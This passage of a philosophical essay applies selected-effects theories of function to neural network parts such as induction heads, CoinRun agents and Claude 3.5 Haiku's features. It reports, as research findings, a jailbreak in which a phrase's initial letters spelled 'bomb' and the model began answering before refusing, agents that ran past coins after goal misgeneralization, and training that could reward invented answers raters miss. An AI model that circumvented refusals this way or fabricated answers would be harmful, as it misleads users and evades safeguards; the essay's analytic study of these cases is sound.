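Path 1 stops growing when e has fallen to 0.01. Path 2's rate is then 2u₂(0.005 − 0.01) = −0.01u₂, so with the same step size it halves about every 693 steps until almost nothing is left. Without path 1, path 2 would have grown to a strength of 1.96 and stayed there. It shrinks because path 1 has reduced the error below the level path 2 needs to maintain its strength.

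Garson and Papineau's example of the rat lacked this dependence on a rival. The remaining error is a reasonable candidate for the common resource that, on Garson's definition, members of a population use. A path can grow only while there is error for it to reduce, and by reducing it, the path leaves less for the others. This makes paths 1 and 2 much more like competing mice than colliding rocks, even if paths don't consume error as mice consume food.

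It is harder to say which components belong to the population. Every weight in a network affects the same loss, so a head competes or cooperates with neurons as well as with other heads. But a head that matters only for French text and one that matters only for computer code will hardly affect each other. Roloff's complaint that nothing determines which population is the right one therefore applies here too, although we can measure how strongly two components interact.

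### Competition between circuits

Researchers have found signs of such competition in trained networks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned clock-face addition, in which 9 + 5 is 2. The network first memorised its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it could do the new sums as well, because it had developed a general method of adding numbers by placing them on a circle. The components that had stored the memorised answers then disappeared.

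The memorised answers were still correct for the training examples, so mistakes do not explain why the components disappeared. More plausibly, the general method left them almost no error to reduce, and weight decay then removed them as it removes path 2. If so, preventing the general method from forming should leave the memorised answers in place.

Circuits sometimes cooperate as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines a network that can answer a question either by using examples in the text it has just been given or by relying more on what its weights have stored. The paper's mathematical model includes both cooperation and competition. The first strategy emerges faster, but training normally favours the second in the long run, so the first fades. When the researchers changed the data so that the item the network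 was asked about matched one of the examples in the text, the second strategy lost its long-run advantage and the first persisted.

Changing the data changed which strategy lasted, which is good evidence that a strategy lasts because of its effects on the data. Garson's definition also allows for the cooperation, because members of a population can help each other use a resource. But a strategy is a way for the whole network to behave, and two strategies may share some heads. To ascribe a function to a head on this basis, we would have to show that the head itself lasted because of what it contributed.

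Yao and colleagues found that one head tracked whether a noun was singular or plural until a second head took over. This doesn't show that the second head displaced the first, which might have declined anyway. We could test this by repeating the training with the second head held at zero. If the first head then kept its role, the second had displaced it, as path 1 displaces path 2.

### How the theories apply

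Neander's definition still excludes networks because it requires genotypes, and networks meet only part of Millikan's account of direct functions. The heads in a layer provide the contrast she requires, since some copy tokens and others don't, and training may strengthen the ones that copy. But her account also requires this contrast to lead to the item being reproduced more or its family spreading. A head that grows stronger hasn't spread, unless we count growth as spreading.

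Her account of derived functions applies much more easily. Engineers have reproduced gradient descent in one project after another because it lowers the loss. It can therefore have the function of producing whatever weights lower the loss on the data it is given, and a head it produces can derive a function from it. Most objections to calling training a form of selection don't affect this argument. A honeybee's dance can have the derived function of pointing to the nectar even though a single bee produces it without trying out rival dances first. But the head's function would depend on what the training procedure is for, so this account would not satisfy someone who wanted the function to come from the head's own history.

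Shea's stabilised functions also fit gradient descent, since learning from feedback can produce them. In his example, a child throws harder after the ball falls short of the basket, rather than varying her throws at random. If her throwing can have a function even though her corrections are directed, then directed change in a network doesn't rule out functions there either.

The kind of feedback may still matter. According to Butlin, the feedback in supervised learning specifies the correct output for the input just given. Pre-training works much like this, since it compares the model's prediction with the word that really came next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward that follows the output the system actually produced. InstructGPT, for example, is a version of the language model GPT-3 fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to give responses that human users judged to be good.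 A response received a reward only after the model had produced it, which is closer to credit for past performance. Even then, gradient descent calculates which weights to change, so the objection about credit still applies to the individual head.

On Garson's theory, the answer varies more from case to case. The theory applies best where components depend on the same error and the losers are removed, as in the layered network with weight decay. It applies badly to the network with one weight per input, where both weights survive and neither needed any past performance to grow. Real networks have many layers, and many are trained with some form of decay, so they are probably closer to the first case. But that has to be shown for the component in question, not inferred from the fact that gradient descent produced it.

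### Selection by degrees

All this assumes that a process either is selection or isn't. The philosopher John Matthewson has argued that selection comes in degrees, and Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, discusses what this means for functions. Matthewson compares nose hairs, which keep out particles, with a channel that carries chloride ions across cell membranes. Selection has favoured both, but lacking a working channel causes cystic fibrosis, which is far worse for survival than lacking nose hairs. Selection is also weaker in a small population with plenty of food than in one where food is scarce. But people usually think that an item either has a function or lacks it. Matthewson concludes that selected effects theorists must either find a natural threshold at which selection becomes strong enough to confer a function or accept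 that functions come in degrees too. He doubts that such a threshold exists.

The two-path network also has no threshold at which selection begins. Its result changes gradually as the second signal is strengthened from x₂ = 0.5z to x₂ = 0.99z, where the two signals are almost equally strong. Without decay, the layered paths at 0.99z end near 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.95 and 0.10. With decay, path 2 still dies out eventually, but it halves only about every 35,000 steps instead of every 693, so most of path 2 would remain if the engineers stopped training after 10,000 steps.

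Kingsbury replies that there is one principled threshold: any selection above zero is enough for a full proper function. She holds that our interests may determine which functions we notice, but not which exist. Matthewson considers this implausible because a huge number of traits must have helped some ancestor at some time, perhaps even the sound of the heart. Kingsbury answers that the rule still excludes many accidental benefits. For example, holding up glasses isn't a function of noses, because having no nose to rest glasses on never caused people to have fewer children. She grants that a few such examples don't prove that the threshold is right.

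The rule is more problematic for networks, because gradient descent updates the weights on every batch of text. Suppose one batch contains a misprint, and the update slightly increases one weight because this helps to predict the misprint. If any degree of selection is enough, and this update counts as selection, then part of the weight's function is to predict a misprint that may never occur again. Weight decay reduces the problem by halving what remains of the increase every 693 steps, at the rates used above, unless later text supports it. But a misprint near the end of training would still leave a trace and confer a function.

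The alternative is to accept that functions come in degrees. Garson notes that this follows if functions depend on populations, since a group is more or less of a population depending on how much its members interact. This is awkward in medicine, because theories that define disease as a failure of function are supposed to limit what counts as a disease, and degrees of function would blur that limit. It may be the better choice for networks, because we can repeat the training with either a rival component or the relevant text removed and measure how much of a component's strength depended on a particular effect. A head that got nearly all its strength from copying would have copying as its function to a high degree, while the weight that once helped with a misprint would have its function only to a negligible degree.

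## Finding out which effect training selected for

The induction head copies tokens, but it has other effects, such as sometimes promoting the wrong surname. Even if gradient descent is the kind of selection that functions require, we still have to find out which of these effects made training strengthen the head.

### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain the difference between selection *of* and selection *for*. The toy is a tube of balls of several sizes, crossed by discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and we can suppose that the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, since they are the ones that reach the bottom, but selection *for* being small, because their size let them through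 the holes.

On selected effects theories, an item's functions are only the effects it was selected for. An effect that accompanies the selected one is a by-product, like the sound a heart makes when it pumps blood. A part of a network can itself be a by-product if it arose in training but none of its effects caused training to strengthen it.

### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot support this distinction, first in a 2007 essay and then in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Polar bears are white and match their surroundings, and in the snow every bear that has one property has the other. A breeder could choose bears for being white, because a breeder can think about whiteness without thinking about camouflage. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor doubts that there are general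 laws about which traits succeed. He concludes that the theory doesn't explain how selection itself distinguishes the two properties, so nothing in it makes it true that selection was for one and not the other. He doesn't deny that one of them caused the bears' success, or that biologists can discover which.

Most of Fodor's critics answer that causation is enough. Seals fail to notice a white bear because it matches the snow, and the same bear on dark rock would go hungry. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Ned Block reply that if a trait caused reproductive success, no further mechanism is needed for it to have been selected for. Sober gives the example of a toy in which colour and size always go together, with the smallest balls green, but only size determines whether a ball gets through a hole. Fodor accepts that the toy selects for size, because we know how it works and therefore what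 would happen to a large green ball. But he thinks that natural selection in general specifies no such mechanism.

Fodor's objection is much weaker against training than against natural selection. He grants that we can distinguish what was selected for from what merely accompanied it once the sorting mechanism is specified, and engineers have specified gradient descent completely. They can also rerun training with data that separates properties that previously occurred together, as a large green ball would separate size from color in Sober's sorting toy.

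The training rule even lets us calculate how much each effect contributed. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose a head adds *s* to the logit of B, the token that followed the current token last time. Let *p* be the average probability that the model gives B in such cases, and *r* the proportion of them in which B really comes next. The slope of the loss with respect to *s* is *p* − 1 when B comes next and *p* when something else does, so on average it is

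r(p − 1) + (1 − r)p = p − r

Gradient descent therefore increases *s* as long as B comes next more often than the model predicts. With *r* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.02, the slope is −0.58, and training strengthens the copying until *p* reaches 0.6.

Suppose the head also adds 0.2*s* to the logit of the comma. The two effects always occur together in the same proportion, as whiteness and camouflage do in the snow. But if commas come next in 10% of these cases and the model already gives them a probability of 10%, the second effect adds 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.10) = 0 to the slope. All of the −0.58 then comes from copying, so at this point in training there is selection of a head that promotes commas, but no selection for promoting them.

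### Where the causal reply runs out

Sometimes two effects are one effect under two descriptions. Adding 2 to the logit of "Finch" gives the same probabilities as subtracting 2 from the logit of every other token, so no experiment could show that training selected a head for raising the "Finch" logit rather than lowering the others, and we don't have to choose between them.

It is harder to tell which effect training selected for when the effects form a chain. The induction head copies "Finch", which raises the probability of "Finch", which lowers the loss. Each link helped to cause the head's success. The heart has a similar chain of effects, since its pumping moves blood, which delivers oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. We could count every link as a function, but every useful part of a network lowers the loss. The link that distinguishes this head from other useful parts is therefore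 a more informative answer to what the head is for.

The reply also gives out when two descriptions of what a part does never came apart in training. If every repeated first name in the training text belonged to the same person as before, a head that copies the old surname and a head that names the person already mentioned would have received the same updates on every batch. We can say what training would have done with other text, but selected effects theories base functions on what actually happened. (The same gap causes trouble for theories of what a component represents.)

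### What the finished network leaves open

Researchers usually start from the finished network, which isn't enough for several reasons. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained transformers with two attention layers on a small artificial task. Each sequence contains two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the pictures again. The network has to give that picture's label. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network has to find the earlier picture and copy its label.

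The trained network got 99.99% of its training sequences right, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing the strongest, head 3, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any one of the other seven made almost no difference. But head 3 could reach 98% accuracy with the other seven removed, and those seven could reach about 98% without head 3. Singh and colleagues warn that removing parts one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss parts that perform the task.

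Ablation at the end of training also shows only present effects. First-layer heads supply information to the induction heads but also have a direct route to the output. Cutting this direct route in the finished network reduced performance by only 0.01 percentage points. When the researchers made the same cut in earlier checkpoints, they found that the route had once helped lower the loss. Training may therefore have strengthened a first-layer head partly for an effect that no longer matters.

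*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of AI has to study how models form, and gives the example of some neurons in image networks that respond only to one class of picture. These neurons looked like good candidates for recognising that class, but later work found that they harmed performance. Further work in 2023 explained them as a vestige of early training.

Even a complete account of how a network works now would not settle which effect training selected for. Egan argues in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that scientists can explain how an animal's visual system processes an image if they know what its cells respond to and what role those cells play, even if they know nothing about past selection. But she also thinks that singling out one of a part's typical effects as what the part is for presupposes some process of selection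 or design.

To find the selected effect, then, we need to examine and repeat the training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts deciding between competing explanations of a model among the uses of such evidence. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. List the component's effects on the text it was trained on.
2. Trace when the component formed and which predictions improved at that time.
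3. Block one effect throughout training and see whether the component still forms.
4. Retrain on data in which the candidate effects come apart.
5. Repeat the training from other random starting weights.

### Listing the effects

Induction heads show why the list should be long. Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by testing whether they copied repeated strings of random tokens. Such strings are rare in ordinary text, so copying them is unlikely to be what training selected for. They also looked at what some of these heads in a 13-billion-parameter model did with more meaningful text. One copied repeated phrases word for word. Another attended to the corresponding place in translations between English, French and German. They gave a third head lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal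 or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same kind of pairing.

A list based on a single task can make a useful head look harmful. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several heads promoted "Mary", but a few consistently lowered its logit, which made the model worse at this task. The researchers suggested that these heads might hedge the model's predictions, reducing its loss when it was wrong.

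McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, then studied one of these heads across the model's training distribution. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it counteracts a prediction of "love". The researchers call this behaviour copy suppression and found that it accounted for about 77% of the head's effect.

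The slope *p* − *r* explains how training could strengthen such a head. Suppose, for illustration, that earlier layers give repeated tokens a probability of 0.30 in some kind of context, but the repetition actually occurs 5% of the time. The slope is then 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so gradient descent lowers the logit. The head may still oppose the right answer in sentences about Mary and John, but this is a harmful side effect of copy suppression, not the effect that training selected for.

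No one can prove that a list of effects is complete. The measurements behind it also come from the finished network, so they may miss effects that mattered only earlier in training.

### Dating the component

The next step is to see when the component formed and what happened to the loss. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same short period. The loss curve also had a visible bump then, which did not coincide with any scheduled change to the training procedure.

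The average loss does not show which predictions improved, so Olsson and colleagues also examined individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During this period, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys", a word the passage repeats. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". Both changes are what we would expect if the new heads were copying.

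Other abilities develop at other times. Trott describes research in which small models' predictions first resembled those of a model that uses only word frequencies, at around step 1,000, and then most resembled those of models that use one preceding word, then two, three and four. A smooth average can also hide sudden improvements on particular kinds of example, according to 2026 work that Biderman and colleagues discuss.

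Dates are most useful for ruling effects out. If an effect appeared only after a head had reached its full strength, it cannot explain how the head reached that strength. But two things can appear together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned at that time to use one layer's output in another, which would have made induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. They also had only 15 points in time to compare for their large models. A component doesn't always have a single date, either. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) finds one phase of learning in the standard induction task, but several phases in a broader task that includes it.

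### Intervening during training

Intervening is better evidence than timing. Olsson and colleagues changed the design of their models so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

new key = a × key here + (1 − a) × key one position back

Training sets *a*, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, a single head can find the place where the preceding token matches the current one, which normally takes two heads in different layers. One-layer models, which normally acquire little in-context learning, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Because the researchers altered what induction requires, this makes a common cause less likely, at least in small models. It shows that induction makes in-context learning possible, but not which of a head's effects training strengthened it for.

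Singh and colleagues intervened more precisely, by holding chosen parts of the network's internal activity at set values from the start of training. They call this *clamping*. Clamping different parts in turn let them divide the induction mechanism into three subcircuits, one each for recording the previous token, matching and copying. When the network had to learn the whole mechanism, it got stuck at 50% accuracy, choosing between the two labels at random, and then improved sharply over about 200,000 iterations. When they supplied the record of the previous token from the start, the sharp improvement took only about 75,000 iterations. When they supplied everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning.

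This is what we would expect from the layered network with two paths, where a weight gets little credit while the weight it works through is weak. Similarly, a head that records the previous token gets little credit for supplying that record until matching and copying become stronger. This suggests that training strengthened the head at least partly because it supplied the record to the induction heads. But first-layer heads also had a direct route to the output, which helped early in training. To find out how much this direct effect mattered, one could cut the direct route throughout training and see whether the head still forms.

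Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Every head learned the task, though later than the full network did. Head 3 learned fastest, which may be why it became the strongest when all eight trained together. So a network doesn't need any particular head to learn the task, and another head would probably have learned it if head 3 had been missing.

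Blocking therefore has to target an effect of the head, not the head itself. In the example with commas, we could cancel what the head adds to the comma's logit at every step and leave the copying alone. If the head still formed, promoting commas would be a by-product. If we cancelled the copying instead and the head failed to form, that would be good evidence that training selected it for copying. It wouldn't be conclusive, because blocking copying also blocks everything that copying leads to, and it leaves more error for the rest of the network to reduce, which changes how the rest develops.

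### Retraining on other data

Changing the data can separate effects that occurred together in the original data. Singh and colleagues found that more kinds of picture slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Each change delayed the induction heads, so the timing alone would not have revealed the cause of the delay. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer texts also delay them. These experiments show what makes each subcircuit harder to learn. To test what the heads are selected for, we would want text in which names recur with a different surname each time. Then *r* would be close to zero, and training should not strengthen copying.

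A retrained network has a different history from the original. Biderman and colleagues distinguish two ways of asking which training examples were responsible for a model's behaviour. Researchers can ask what would happen if they reshuffled the data and trained again, or they can ask how each example affected the model in the actual run. Selected effects theories need an answer to the second question. Retraining can show which effects the training procedure responds to, but whether it responded to them in the original run depends on whether the original data contained examples that made a difference.

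### Other starting weights and by-products

If a component forms from many different random initializations, it is unlikely to be an accident of one of them. That doesn't prove that training selected for it, since a by-product can be just as reliable. For example, every working heart thumps, but thumping is a by-product of pumping blood. A component that doesn't recur may still have been selected for. An attention head may begin copying by chance and then grow stronger because copying lowers the loss.

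Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe a by-product that depends on the starting weights. Some neurons respond to several unrelated features, and the standard explanation is that the network has more features to represent than neurons. The paper showed that neurons can also do this when there are enough of them to represent every feature. Random starting weights may favour the same neuron for two features, and training then strengthens both connections.

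Features could often share a neuron by chance. If each of *n* features settles at random on one of *m* neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/2m. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 100 × 99 / 2,000, or about 5, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. Training may have strengthened a shared neuron's response to each feature because each response was useful. But having one neuron respond to both brought no benefit, so responding to the pair is not a function of the neuron.

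Examining the network before training can also help. Biderman and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible interpretations of a network whose weights are still random. A feature present before training may reflect patterns in the input. Selection during training cannot have created that feature, though it may have preserved it.

By-products can sometimes be recognised by how they come about. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to explain the heat. The radiator heats just as well, but it lacks the bulb's thin wire in a glass tube, which is there to produce light. Elber-Dorozko uses the example to argue that a network trained to play chess may be a poor model of how people play, since brains did not evolve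 for chess.

By the same reasoning, we can check a component by training a network for one candidate effect alone. If a similar mechanism appears, that effect is at least enough to explain it. In the case of the induction head, Singh and colleagues' task rewarded only finding and copying, and networks trained on it developed the same arrangement of two heads that Olsson and colleagues found in models trained on ordinary text. If copying were a by-product of something else that language requires, we would expect a network trained only to copy to use a different mechanism.

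### The agent that went right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, of 10, for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one.

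Training selected the agent's steering for reaching coins by going right. Whenever the agent succeeded in the training levels, it went right, reached the coin and reached the wall. The game gave the reward for reaching the coin, and going right contributed to that reward because it was how the agent got there. Reaching the wall earned nothing, so, like the colour of Sober's balls, it was not what was selected for. An agent that runs past a coin therefore fails to produce an effect for which training selected its steering, whether or not we should call this a malfunction.

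No level in the original training gave a coin-seeking agent any advantage over one that always went right, so we can't conclude that training selected the steering for turning towards coins wherever they are. Suppose that a proportion *q* of the levels had the coin in a random place, and that an agent going right would hit it by accident in half of them. A coin-seeking agent would then earn on average 10 × 0.5 × *q* = 5*q* more per level. This advantage is zero when *q* is zero, as in the original training, and 0.1 when *q* is 2%. An advantage of 0.1 is small compared with a reward of 10, but Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in 2% of the levels was enough to make the agents much better at pursuing it.

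Other experiments show that the coin's position need not be fully random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and then widened the area where the cheese could be, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. These retrained agents have different histories from the original ones, so coin-seeking can be a selected effect in them without having been one in the original agents.

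The agents had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The actor learned from the critic's estimates, so which effect training selected for depends on what the critic responded to as well as on what the game rewarded. Using 950 images from the game, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and that showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. Some updates may therefore have strengthened the actor's steering because it brought the agent near the end wall. Reaching the wall would have been more than a by-product in those updates, although the critic's estimates were high there only because coins had always been beside the wall.

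The wall wasn't the finished actor's target either. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This is good evidence about what the actor had become disposed to do, but it can't settle what training selected the steering for, because the agent could never go through a wall during training.

Correct behaviour can also be misleading about what training selected for. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained on the usual levels learned to pursue the coin when it continued learning on the test levels without any information about reward. If so, reward did not select coin-seeking over going right, because the agent's rewards never distinguished the two.

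In CoinRun we can at least say that the coin produced the reward and the wall did not. We can't draw a similar distinction in another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 cases the researchers counted, which shows that it had learned to rely more on colour than on shape. But in training it was rewarded for reaching an object that was both yellow and a line, and neither property did more than the other to produce the reward. We can say that training selected the steering for reaching that object, but the rewards don't make it true that the steering was selected for reaching yellow things rather than lines.

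## Judging whether a component malfunctions

An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun fails to produce an effect for which training selected its steering, but nothing in the agent is necessarily broken. Healthy things often fail at their functions, as eyes do in total darkness. In *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, Graham gives the example of a car in mint condition that can't go anywhere because a mechanic has put it on a lift. When doctors and mechanics say something is malfunctioning, they usually mean that it couldn't do its job even in suitable conditions. This stricter sense is the useful one for networks, because a network can produce a bad result without having a broken part.

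### Ways to get a bad result

The simplest is damage. In a common format, a computer stores the weight 0.5 as 32 binary digits, eight of which record its order of magnitude. If a memory fault flips the most important of those eight, 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An induction head that computes its scores with this weight will no longer find the earlier "Orla", even in text just like its training text. On a selected effects theory, the head still has the function of copying, because the fault can't change its history, so it is malfunctioning. Engineers can confirm the damage by comparing the weights with a saved copy, which no doctor can do with a heart. (Propensity accounts have more trouble here. Keeling and Paterson (2022), in *Proper functions*, reject accounts based on dispositions because they either can't accommodate malfunction or give traits too many functions.)

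A sound part can also fail because the input is unfamiliar. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses when asked directly how to make a bomb. The researchers gave it a phrase whose initial letters spelled "bomb", and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, began to answer, and refused only in its next sentence. Their analysis suggests that the model assembled the word letter by letter and, even after writing it, did not connect it with the request for instructions. When they artificially activated a feature for making bombs at that point, the features for harmful requests became active too. The parts responsible for refusing therefore seem to have been in working order but without the input they normally depend on, which in Millikan's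 terms means they were outside their Normal conditions.

Components that work properly make errors in familiar conditions too. Suppose an induction head is processing the kind of text on which training strengthened it, and the token it copies comes next in 60% of cases. The head promotes the wrong token in the other 40%. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* argues that the mistakes of living things are a distinct phenomenon, not just a kind of malfunction. The same seems true of the induction head's mistakes, because the head still copies successfully when copying does not lower the loss.

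A by-product cannot malfunction, because it has no function. Suppose an engineer notices that a neuron responds to French text and uses it to sort documents, although this response is a by-product of something else. If the neuron does not respond to Canadian French, it is a poor language detector, but it is not malfunctioning. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) make the same point in *On malfunctioning software* about a telephone used as a doorstop.

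A by-product can still be a nuisance. Floridi and colleagues distinguish *dysfunction*, in which an artifact does its job worse than we can reasonably expect of its type, from *misfunction*, in which it does its job but also has a harmful effect that it need not have had. A camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer misfunctions. A car's exhaust fumes don't count as misfunction as long as no comparable car can run without them, but an annoying squeal does. An induction head unavoidably lowers other tokens' probabilities, which is like the exhaust. If a head promotes commas along with names, that is more like the squeal, because another head could copy names without doing it. A selected effects theorist can agree that such a head needs repair without saying that it fails to perform its function.

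Finally, a part can do exactly what training selected it for and still dismay the model's users. Suppose someone misspells a colleague's name at the top of a letter, and the model repeats the misspelling throughout. People who misspell a name once often do so again, so copying misspellings lowered the loss on the training text, and the induction head that does the copying is functioning properly. Similarly, a part that stores someone's private phone number may have formed because the number appeared on many web pages and reciting it lowered the loss each time.

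### An invented answer

Real cases are harder to sort. Lindsey and colleagues also investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes things up. They replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation built from 30 million features, traced how these features affected one another, and tested the resulting hypotheses on the original model. (They got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

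The model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when the model is answering a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for known names and known answers suppress them, so the model answers when the question is about Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model answered with a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

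The same mechanism can let through a false answer even when researchers do not intervene. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

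There is no sign of damage here. The best classification depends on what training selected the known-name features for, which we can examine with a simplified system of rewards. Suppose that in fine-tuning a correct answer earned 1, declining to answer earned 0, and an invented answer earned −1. Let k be the proportion of questions about familiar names that the model could answer correctly. Suppressing the refusal then earned on average

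k − (1 − k) = 2k − 1

With k = 0.9, this is 0.8, so training would strengthen the suppression even though a tenth of the answers were invented. Each invented answer lowered the average and so counted against the suppression. Training selected the features for letting through answers the model knew, and a familiar name was usually a good sign that it knew the answer. Karpathy's name is familiar, but the model apparently could not recall a paper of his. On this history, the known-name features are sound but were operating outside their Normal conditions.

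The verdict depends on the training history. Invented citations look plausible, and raters may not check them. If raters mistook a proportion m of the inventions for correct answers, the average reward for an invention was m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1, which is positive when m is more than a half. In that case, training would have favoured answering whenever the name was familiar, whether or not the answer was true, and the features would have done what training selected them for. Lindsey and colleagues say that fine-tuning trains models to avoid inventing answers, which makes the first history more likely, but only the reward records could show which history is correct.

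The parts that supplied the title are easier to classify. Pre-training rewards plausible guesses at the next words, and a well-known deep learning paper was a plausible guess for a researcher in that field, so these parts did what pre-training selected them for. A network can therefore give a false answer when none of its parts is malfunctioning. But the account of the mechanism is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features' activity a great deal to get interesting effects, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

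### Arguments that nothing malfunctions

The verdict about the corrupted induction head holds only if an item can keep a function it can no longer perform. The philosopher Paul Davies argued in 2000 that selected effects theories can't explain this, although their defenders present it as one of their main advantages. Selection favoured hearts that pumped, so on his view the kind that has the function of pumping includes only hearts that can pump. A heart that can't pump doesn't belong to the kind, so it lacks that function and can't malfunction. A defender might say that the kind includes all hearts, whether or not they can pump. Davies answers that the definition would then shift from one group of hearts to another, since its earlier conditions are about hearts that did pump.

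But a definition can have one condition for items that earned a function and another for items that inherit it. If a king gave a family a title because an ancestor was brave, the present heir holds the title even if he is a coward. The condition for inheriting has to be fairly strict. Otherwise, any lump of tissue that grew where a heart should be would count as a failing heart. Millikan requires that the item came from the same kind of process as the others, even if the process went wrong.

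Davies's argument is weakest for a head that copied throughout training and was then damaged. The head once had the capacity to copy, so to exclude it he has to assume that an item leaves the kind as soon as it loses the capacity. The selected effects definition doesn't require this assumption. His conclusion seems right about a head that never learned to copy, since nothing in its history gives it that function.

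Floridi and colleagues reach a related conclusion about software, that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction. They define dysfunction by comparison with other things of the same type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is dysfunctional because it fails more often than other motors of its type. But all copies of a program contain the same instructions, so no copy can be less reliable than the rest unless the hardware is at fault. If a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but wrote an instruction to add them, every copy adds them correctly, and the mistake is in the design. Floridi and colleagues therefore reject Millikan's view that a member of any functional category can be defective.

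They also consider a scratched CD-ROM that corrupts one instruction in a copy, and would blame the hardware for such faults. A corrupted weight is the same kind of case. If "the induction head" means the pattern of numbers that the engineers released, it can't break, because damage to one copy doesn't change the pattern. If it means the part now running on a particular computer, that part can no longer copy. It is still malfunctioning even if a faulty memory chip is the cause, just as a failing heart is still failing when the cause is a blocked artery.

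Floridi and colleagues blame the designer for a fault that every copy shares. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument rests on untenable presuppositions, including one they call "complete control". In a summary of the paper, de Haas (2025) explains that the argument treats software as self-contained and as fixing the behaviour of the machines that run it, and that modern software and computers are too complex for this. Networks give a further reason to doubt the argument, because nobody wrote the induction head in the way that the programmer wrote the "add" instruction. That part therefore has no design that could contain the mistake.

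### Plantinga's case

Everyone agrees that a corrupted head is faulty. A fault that selection favours is a bigger problem for a selected effects theory, because the theory will count it as proper functioning. This is the endorsement of malfunction objection, and the best-known example is Alvin Plantinga's, in chapter 11 of *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993).

In Plantinga's example, which Graham quotes at length, a dictator like Hitler has his scientists induce a mutation in some members of a group he persecutes. People born with the mutation see little except a uniform light green, and opening their eyes causes constant and severe pain. The dictator has the group's unmutated members killed before they are old enough to have children, and spares everyone else. After some generations, the group's surviving members have these eyes because having them kept their ancestors alive. Yet it seems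 absurd to say that the eyes are working properly, or that a doctor who tried to restore someone's sight would be interfering with their function. Plantinga concludes that proper functions require a designer, and treats this as an argument for the existence of God.

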